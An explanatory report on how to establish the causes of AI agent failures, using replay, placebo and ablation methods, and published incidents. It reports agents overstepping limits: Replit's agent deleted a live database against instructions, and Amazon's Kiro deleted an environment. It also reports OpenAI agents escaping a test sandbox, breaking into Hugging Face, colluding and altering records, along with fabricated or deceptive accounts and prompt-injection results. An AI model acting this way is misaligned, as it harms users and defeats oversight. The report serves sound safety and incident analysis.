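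However, the benchmark's designers had placed the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. Attacks through service responses worked 57.9% of the time, and attacks through local material 56.5%. After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference. The data therefore cannot show whether the route makes an attack more or less likely to work.

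The researchers could find where the agent first encountered the attacker's text in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. The local figure was below the 70% minimum they had set before calculating any outcomes, so they declared the measurement unusable.

### Changing what the agent sees

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. Investigators should restore a saved state from the middle of the run and let the same agent continue from it, with a history that differs only in the respect that the claim names. They describe four ways to change the history:

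| Change | What investigators do | Example from the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct an error where it stands, or substitute a correct history | Put back the missing line with the €6,000 limit |
| Provenance swap | Keep the words but change who appears to have written them | Present the €7,500 memory note as a message from the manager |
| Placebo history | Substitute harmless text with the same length and number of turns | Replace the €7,500 note with an equally long note about parking |
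| Counterfactual injection | Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none | Add the €7,500 note to an order that stayed within its limit |

Researchers had already used each of these. The experiment that moved a false claim from a model's own reasoning into a memory note was a provenance swap. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers replaced most of the record of an 80-round game with invented rounds of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

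Removing a suspected cause from a failed run tests whether the failure depended on it, while adding it to a successful run tests whether it is enough to produce the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simulated car that crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash without the others. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, though, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two alone would not cause it.

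A factor can be a cause even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose the €7,500 note and a clause allowing the agent to pay preferred suppliers 25% more were each enough to cause the overspending. Removing only one would not prevent it, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

A corrected history must also match the rest of the restored state. If the history contains no order from the agent but the supplier's system does, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. Investigators can avoid this by restarting from a point before the error, or by changing the history and the supplier's records together.

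### Is the restored state the one that failed?

Investigators can learn about the original failure from a replay only if the restored state resembles the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states in AgentCE-Bench, an environment for testing agents. Tool calls failed at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%. A fixed script made the calls, so no model added randomness.

Each saved state was restored into five identical copies, with the same random seed as the original run. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

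The saved state had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. The seed fixes the order of those numbers, but every copy started again from the first one, while the original run was already partway through. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

Comparing the copies with one another would have missed this problem, and so would comparing final results. The final results never differed because the script retried failed calls. Nobody has measured whether such differences change the choices of an agent that uses a real model.

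Other faults can be just as hard to notice. In AppWorld, a second test environment, the researchers restored a database by copying its files, but the software kept using the old version in memory without reporting an error. They caught this only because they compared fingerprints of the data.

Exact replay may be impossible with a rented model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of the four comparable calls gave the same output, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. Four calls is a tiny sample, but the result fits other evidence that hosted models vary between runs. An operator that rents its model should therefore compare failure rates and always include replays with nothing changed.

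### How existing methods intervene

Several methods now change one point in a failed run and let the agent continue from there. This matters because an edited transcript alone cannot show whether the agent would have recovered from the error, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out.

The change can be a new plan or instruction, as in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), or a corrected version of a single step, as in *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026). *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a patch that matches the diagnosis and uses the result to refine its choice of the step at fault. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) can also have the model repeat a decision with the same input, to measure how much the outcome depends on that decision.

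| Method | What happens after the change | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The agents continue from a saved state, three times for each edit | 18–28% of edited attempts succeeded on general assistant tasks, and 49% on mathematics |
| CausalFlow | The later steps run again, or a model predicts the result | 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs repaired |
| REFLECT | The agent continues from the recorded conversation | More accurate at finding the faulty step than other methods using the same model, on four benchmarks |
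| Causal Agent Replay | The agent continues many times, giving a range of outcomes | Found the planted causes in two synthetic models |

A failed repair counts against a diagnosis only if the agent carried out the change. Ma and colleagues call a diagnosis validated if at least two of three edited runs succeed, and refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but got little closer to the goal. Of 99 edited attempts on one set of assistant tasks, 16 validated the diagnosis, 5 partially validated it and 21 refuted it. The other 57 were inconclusive, mostly because the agents failed to carry out the edit.

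One refuted diagnosis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved PDF handling, three of the inconclusive cases succeeded. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), which describes a method for improving scaffolding, includes a check that would help here. The check involves looking in the execution records for proof that a change took effect and comparing the results with conditions written down beforehand.

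It also matters whether somebody ran the changed version. Bonagiri and colleagues ran the repaired programs in their coding tasks, but for web research they had a model predict whether the repaired run would succeed. They checked 30 repairs from each of two web benchmarks by hand and found that the prediction was right for about 91% and 86% of the repairs it had accepted. The model that wrote the corrections had also seen the right answer, which investigators of a real failure often do not have. When the model was not shown the answer, the repair rate on one of those benchmarks fell by 21 percentage points, and the full method had repaired only 21.9% of the failures there.

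Some repaired runs would have succeeded without the repair. Under the DoVer rule, an edit counts as validated if at least two of three reruns succeed. If an unedited rerun succeeds 30% of the time, a useless edit would pass about 22% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues use a looser rule, under which a step counts as a cause if at least one of three replacements leads to success. If each rerun had a 20% chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, an irrelevant step would pass 49% of the time.

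*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) measured this problem in code repair. Starting from the same failed program, models rewrote either the passage that test results marked as most suspicious, a random passage of the same length, or the whole program. Rewriting the suspicious passage succeeded only 3.2 percentage points more often than rewriting the random one, short of the preset threshold of 5 points. Writing a new program worked better than either. An operator that saw only the successful targeted repairs could easily have credited the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues did include a placebo and a deliberately wrong step as controls, but ran them at a slightly higher temperature than the main replays.

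A successful repair does not show that investigators have found every fault. In the robot tests, 49 of Claude Opus 5.5's repairs to robots with two faults passed every hidden check, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults. The remaining faults caused no failure by themselves but could do harm if another fault appeared later. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each make the same failed task succeed, so a successful edit may not identify the only cause.

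### Locating the point of commitment and sharing out joint causes

Rerunning an agent from an early step also reruns every later step. If the purchasing agent restarts from its first message, it may avoid overspending because it makes a better decision at step 20, and the first message will look like a cause. Shah therefore tests each step in turn and chooses the latest one at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. After that point, the run is committed to failure. In the chair order, this point cannot be later than the step that places the order.

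This shows where the agent made the decision, but not why. To learn whether the price, the note or the wording of the limit caused the error, investigators still have to change each one.

Responsibility is also hard to divide when a failure requires two errors at once. Suppose the chairs go over budget only if the searcher omits the tax and the buyer skips a final check. Correcting only the searcher's error prevents the overspend, so the searcher appears fully responsible. Correcting only the buyer's error also prevents it, so the buyer appears fully responsible too, and the two shares add up to 200%.

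Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one increases the chance of failure. If two mistakes cause failure only in combination, each gets half the responsibility. In an artificial example with two such steps and an irrelevant third, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. The scores summed to 0.909, compared with the correct total of 0.91.

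Shah tested the method on small mathematical models with known answers and has not validated it on real agent failures. The method also excludes tools with real side effects, such as making a purchase. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the four methods comes with a measurement of how closely its restored runs match the originals.

### Inherited code compared with reset code

The cause may also be in the environment the agent works on. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChainSWE* with 100 chains of related software bugs, 304 in total. In one condition, seven models fixed each bug in code that still contained their own earlier fixes. In the other, the researchers reset the code before each bug and applied the correct fixes for the earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues proposed this kind of test for their own projects but had not run it.

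On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs with reset code and 36.5% with inherited code. Results by position in the chain rule out the explanation that later bugs are simply harder. These are the figures for GPT-5.5:

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, with correct earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Inherited, with the agent's own fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

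The inherited conversation mattered much less than the inherited code. Agents that started a fresh conversation for each bug fixed 36.5% of the bugs, and agents that kept the old conversation fixed 36.9%. An operator who responded to such failures by clearing the agent's conversation would have left the inherited code, the larger factor, unchanged.

Jin and colleagues also found that 318 of 663 individual failures on later bugs (48%) became successes when the code was reset. They attribute all 318 to the agent's earlier work, which is probably too many, since some failed attempts would succeed on a second try with the same code. They also kept only chains in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs with reset code, which may have widened the gap between results with inherited and reset code. Even so, all seven models did worse with inherited code in every setting, so the average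 effect is much better established than the cause of any one failure.

### A worked case with a placebo

In an invented example, an agent that checks invoices should approve one only if the goods have arrived, but it has approved one for goods that had not. Its memory contained a long note from an earlier run that said this supplier often delivers late and is always reliable. The natural explanation is that the agent trusted the supplier because of the note.

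The operator restores the agent's state from just before the decision and runs the agent 40 times with the note, 40 times without it, and 40 times with an equally long note about office parking. It alternates between the three versions so that any change in the hosted model during the day affects them all equally.

| Memory contains | Wrong approvals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect note | 12 in 40 | 30% |
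| No note | 3 in 40 | 7.5% |
| The parking note | 11 in 40 | 27.5% |

Removing the suspect note reduces the failure rate by 22.5 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.075 × 0.925/40) ≈ 0.084

and 1.96 times that is about 16 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 39 points. The interval excludes zero, so the note's presence is very probably a causal factor for this invoice. Its size is uncertain, since an effect of 6 points might not justify much work and an effect of 39 would be urgent.

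With only the first two rows of the table, the operator would probably have blamed the note's advice and rewritten it. But the parking note, which doesn't mention suppliers, led to almost as many wrong approvals. If only the advice mattered, the failure rate with the parking note should have been about 7.5%. If any text of that length had the same effect, it should have been about 30%. The result, 11 failures in 40, favours the length explanation. At exactly those rates, it would be about 1,300 times more likely if length were the cause, but the true rate without a note could easily be 15%, and then the ratio would be only about 7.

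The experiment also does not show that the advice had no effect. The difference between the two notes is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 22. The operator would need about 290 runs with each note to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 20%.

The experiment also does not show how extra text causes wrong approvals. The extra text might lead the scaffolding to cut the rule about arrived goods, or the model might follow the rule less reliably when more text surrounds it. The saved inputs would show whether the rule was there. If it was, the operator could repeat the rule just before the decision and see whether the failures stop.

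Nobody can tell whether the note caused the original failure, either. About 3 of the 12 failures would be expected even without the note. If the note never prevents a failure, it caused about three-quarters of the failures that occurred with it, but the original run may not be one of them. The result also applies to only one invoice. Forty runs on each of several invoices would show whether long notes are a general problem. The operator should then calculate the uncertainty across invoices, because runs on the same invoice resemble one another.

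### When nobody can replay the run

If the developer has retired the model, a replay with its successor shows whether the successor makes the same mistake. This helps the operator decide what to repair, but it does not explain what the old model did. The operator can still test the parts that do not involve a model. It can call the price tool to see whether the price includes tax, and run the scaffolding's shortening code on the saved messages to see whether the limit disappears. These tests can confirm that the agent received a misleading price, but not that it would have bought cheaper chairs if it had received the right one.

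The outside world may also have changed since the run. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) rebuilt earlier states by repeating an agent's recorded commands in a fresh environment. It excluded runs it could not rebuild faithfully and reported how many remained. An operator should do the same, because the runs that are easy to rebuild may be the simplest, and the causes of their failures may not be typical.

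If repeating the whole run would take too much time or compute, investigators can repeat only the step in question. When the agent placed the chair order at step 28, they can restart from the saved input to that step and generate only the decision. This can test any explanation that concerns the model's input at that step, but not an explanation of how earlier steps produced that input.

Past runs can provide weaker evidence. If even one order overspent in the same way before the agent saved the old memory note, the note is not the only cause. If every overspent order came later, another change in the same week could still be responsible. Comparing similar orders reduces this problem, but investigators can match orders only on features that somebody recorded.

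*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data analysis system where the conditions of a session may have changed by the time investigators try to reproduce it. The investigators state explicit hypotheses, test questions about database queries with read-only comparisons, and record discrepancies they can't explain. A post-mortem written without replaying the failure should do the same, and explain why there was no replay.

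### Three grades of support

An operator can grade each causal claim by the strongest test it has passed. This scale is a proposal based on the evidence above, not an established standard.

| Grade | What investigators have done | What they could write about the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the record | Looked for evidence against the explanation and found none | "The invoice is what we would expect if the price tool left out the tax." |
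| Better than named rivals | Found evidence that is much less likely under each rival they name | "The agent's input contained the full limit and no old note, and the tool returned €150. We have not tested whether a correct price would have changed the order." |
| Confirmed by intervention | Changed one link, checked that the change took effect, and compared repeated runs with unedited ones | "Correcting the price reduced overspending from 18 in 20 replays to 1 in 20." |

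For the highest grade, the result should also match a prediction that investigators wrote down beforehand. If the change adds or removes text, they also need a placebo.

The grade describes the evidence for an explanation, not whether the explanation is true. An AI investigator that names the right cause without checking it, as GPT-5 often did in the cloud tests, still gets only a low grade, because its operator has no way of knowing that the diagnosis is right.

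Claims in the same post-mortem can have different grades. For the invoice agent, the claim that removing the long note reduces wrong approvals of this invoice is confirmed by intervention. The claim that the note's advice misled the agent is at most consistent with the record, because a note about parking led to almost as many wrong approvals. The claim that the scaffolding cut the rule to make room for the note has no grade until somebody reads the saved input.

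## What do published investigations show?

Investigators of real failures seldom get comparisons as clean as the one with the parking note. Customers are waiting for a repair, the records were kept for other purposes, and the investigators often work for the company whose product failed. The most detailed published cases concern a shop run by an agent, two periods of poor quality in Anthropic's products, damage linked to coding agents at Replit and Amazon, and an intrusion by OpenAI's models into another company's systems. In several, the first explanation proved wrong or incomplete.

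### Project Vend: a better shop, for unclear reasons

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit but lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes the steepest loss to metal cubes that the agent sold for less than it had paid. The agent also gave discounts to customers who pressed for them, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

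The investigators had helped set up the shop, and their account draws on the agent's messages, notes and finances. They thought it very likely that many of the mistakes happened because the agent needed more scaffolding, such as clearer prompts and better business tools. They also speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

It is hard to tell from the messages alone which of these explanations is right. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. The agent replied that this was a good point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The plan may have been missing from the agent's input, which better memory tools could fix, or it may have been there and the agent granted the next customer a discount anyway. The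 agent's input when it offered the first new discount would show whether the plan was still there, but Anthropic did not publish it.

For about a day, Anthropic's agent claimed to be a person who could deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. It later told employees that somebody had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. It recorded in its notes that it had learned this at a meeting with Anthropic's security team, but no such meeting took place. Anthropic rejected the agent's account and wrote that it did not know what had triggered the confusion, which is more useful in a post-mortem than a plausible guess.

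The second phase was a poor test of the early explanations because many things changed during it. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says the shop had largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. By then, the team had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed each item's cost. It had also added a second agent as chief executive and a third to sell clothing, and opened shops in New York and London. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. The team kept changing the system throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases.

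The improvement is therefore consistent with the scaffolding explanation, but a better model or easier customers could also explain it. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. This is plausible because prices and quoted waiting times rose, as expected, but Anthropic reports no period in which only this procedure changed.

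Discounts alone would have been a misleading measure of the chief executive agent's performance. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the whole price of an item. The agent also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. It suggests that the chief executive shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Running the chief executive on a different model would have tested that explanation.

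Andon Labs also compares models more cleanly in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which has each model run a vending machine business for a simulated year and averages five runs. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 (±$1,074), Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (±$2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (±$1,181). The gap between the first two suggests that changing the model can matter a lot, while the gap between the two Claude models is too small to be meaningful. A similar comparison for the office shop would need at least four versions, with the old and new models each using the old and new tools.

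Andon Labs has since opened a larger shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders say they are monitoring every interaction and analysing the traces.

### Claude's quality in 2025: complaints before metrics

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that engineers could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three faults. All three were in the systems that run the model for customers:

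- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put stray characters into answers, such as Thai script in reply to an English question.
- A code change in late August exposed a flaw in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's TPU chips. The model could lose its most probable next word.

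The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong server, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of getting at least one bad answer. In practice, a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got one bad answer after another while others got none. Their reports were accurate, but looked like noise because they contradicted each other.

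Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the right result. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day. The engineers had records of both complaints and changes but no good way to match them.

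Anthropic published its diagnosis in stages. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded on 9 September that Anthropic had announced two faults and resolved both. On 12 September, Anthropic added on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second fault had also affected Claude Opus 3. The post-mortem, published on 17 September, described three faults.

The chip fault shows why engineers distrust the phrase "root cause". In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped its most probable word, and they added a workaround. By August 2025, they believed they had found the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second flaw, a shortcut for finding the most probable words that sometimes returned completely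 wrong results.

This second flaw is among the best-tested causes in any of the published cases. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced it, then showed that changing only the hardware removed it, because the same program gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic has weaker evidence about which customers the flaw affected, and it qualifies its claims accordingly. It confirmed the flaw in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports compatible with the flaw, so it wrote in the post-mortem only that the flaw could have affected that model. It had made a stronger claim on its status page five days earlier. On Sonnet 4, engineers could not reproduce the flaw despite an extensive search, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

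### Claude Code in 2026: four explanations in public

A similar problem arose with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default for reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers | Faster but less capable work | 7 April |
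| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | Worse code, in combination with other prompt changes | 20 April |

Several other explanations came first. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her sessions with the agent. She found that the decline coincided with a new setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the setting changed only the display. Saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone analysing them might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped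 reasoning. He pointed instead to two deliberate changes, the lower effort default and "adaptive thinking", which varies how long the model reasons.

Cherny dropped part of this explanation about five hours later, after a user sent him the identifiers of five bad sessions. He reported that the logs showed every request in them had used high effort, so the lower default could not be responsible. The agent had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, whereas the turns with long reasoning were correct. He now suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off.

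The user tried this and soon reported similar failures. Another user said it made a huge difference. Neither reported repeating the same task with the setting on and off, so these reports cannot show whether the setting caused the failures. The final post-mortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic ruled it out.

The post-mortem also leaves the timing of the decline unclear. Laurenzo estimated that the depth of reasoning had fallen 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. The reasoning missing from her transcripts may have produced that result, as Cherny suggested. If the fall was real, something other than those changes must have contributed to it.

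Users again noticed the problems before they appeared in Anthropic's internal metrics. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced them. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They later gave two models the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, although looking for a known fault is easier than reviewing everyday changes.

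Anthropic tested the effect of the 25-word instruction with an ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop in both models is less likely to be chance, but Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores usually vary. The instruction was live for only four days in April, so it can't account for the complaints in March.

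Outside measurements suggested a much larger decline. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). His figure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it is not comparable with the 3%. Anthropic has not published enough information to calculate the combined effect of the three changes.

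Many users believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes, and it says it never intentionally degrades its models. The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggested. All three changes were meant to reduce delay or the amount of text the model processed, so Anthropic may have made them to economise. The post-mortem explains how the changes did harm, but the technical evidence does not show whether economising was a motive.

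In both investigations, users were right that something had changed, but their general complaints did not identify the cause. In the 2026 post-mortem, Anthropic credits the users who submitted feedback from inside the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. These two cases cannot show how often a wave of complaints is justified, because a company has little reason to publish a post-mortem when it finds nothing wrong.

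### Replit and Amazon: the agent or its permissions?

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had panicked and that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin restored the data using Replit's rollback function. He published the evidence in posts on X, including screenshots of his exchanges with the agent.

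Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He did not dispute that the agent had done it. His main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working in development could not reach live data. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

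Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored an instruction, but the main remedy limited what the agent could reach. The separation should prevent this kind of loss whatever made the agent act, so it is a sensible first repair, but it does not explain why the instruction failed. The agent may no longer have had the instruction in its input, may not have recognised the command as a change, or may have given the instruction too little weight. The agent's statement "I panicked" does not help distinguish between these explanations. Masad said that Replit would conduct a post-mortem, but the company does not seem to have published one that tests them.

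The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 followed a decision by the company's coding agent, Kiro. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon rejected the claim that Kiro was to blame.

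Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the disruption affected one tool that customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* also quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently.

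Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error but objects that in this case an agent made it. On the facts both sides have given, the misconfigured role and the agent's choice were both causal factors. The agent could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the environment would have survived if the agent had made a less drastic choice with the permissions it had. The misconfigured role therefore does not by itself support the words "not AI".

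Amazon's stronger argument, that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, could be tested. Investigators could copy the environment, give the agent the same task and permissions many times, and count how often it deletes everything. They could then repeat the test with engineers. If the agent and the engineers deleted everything about equally often, Amazon would have a good case. If the agent did so in one attempt in 20 and the engineers in one in 1,000, using the agent would have raised the risk fiftyfold, even though the permissions were wrong in both cases.

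The remedy also depends on what happened to the request for authorisation. If somebody approved the deletion, investigators would need to examine what the approval screen showed. If somebody had switched the requests off, they would need to examine who can change that setting. If the agent acted without asking when it should have asked, Kiro would need repair. AWS produced an internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and says it has since added numerous safeguards. The public statements include no log, task description or permission settings against which to check either account.

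The parties also had interests in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Gizmodo, pressed its own engineers to use it over rival tools. "User error" has an unusual meaning here because Amazon employed the user, built the agent and ran the system that failed, so the fault lay within Amazon whichever of them caused the failure. When different companies hold those roles, who must answer to customers is a legal question that a finding about causes does not settle.

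### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: outsiders with access

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated with its own staff and outside security advisers. It also invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the models had behaved. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

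Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others.

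For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can help reconstruct an attack, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part because it contains few that stayed out. METR pointed out in its second private report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. OpenAI had selected these more broadly, by whether an agent had used the main channel through which the agents exchanged messages. From these, METR estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the channel had joined the attack, whereas the first set alone might have suggested that nearly all of them had.

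Even the broader set includes only agents that found the channel, although OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the same tests. It can therefore show how participants differed from one another, but not why most agents never took part.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete these records were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Few post-mortems include such a figure, and it lets readers judge how much the missing part could matter. The researchers also found that agents had altered some of the records, though only on a small scale as far as they could tell.

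The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Without these times, investigators can't be sure that a message came before the action it supposedly prompted. On the second visit, the researchers developed a way to estimate the times and checked it against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. METR warns that its published timelines may still have small errors.

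Until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, referred to a phase of a joint project, when it was actually the name of an agent. The mistake is easy to make, and it matters for attribution because a message about a stage in a shared plan and a message about a particular agent support different accounts of who influenced whom. Reading more under the wrong interpretation might not have exposed the mistake.

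### How far the AI analysts could be trusted

Nobody could have read all the evidence, because many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.

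METR reports several errors that it took some time to catch. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described non-existent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers had another analyst, running on the same model, review the case. It suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the act was, which moved the finding further from the truth.

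GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but says it might not have noticed if they had. Using another developer's model as the analyst would have avoided part of this problem, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its unredacted transcripts to a competitor.

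METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Its researchers checked samples by hand, but the extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. Numbers that the researchers could check with a second method, such as the completeness estimate, deserve more confidence than the analysts' selection of revealing anecdotes.

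### What the agreed scope left out

The strongest criticism of the investigation is that its scope excluded a possible cause of the agents' behaviour. METR partly attributes the behaviour to the fact that many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as set (30–40%, by the test authors' estimate), which led agents to look for other ways to pass. But a researcher at OpenAI mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they cooperated, and the investigation's scope did not cover that training.

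OpenAI states in its technical report that the research model responsible for most of the activity was trained while agents already had an unintended way to exchange messages and reach the internet. This is more reason to think that training mattered. If the behaviour began there, fixing the test would remove the opportunity for it, but the model would still have the tendency. METR's terms excluded those earlier incidents, so readers have only OpenAI's account of them.

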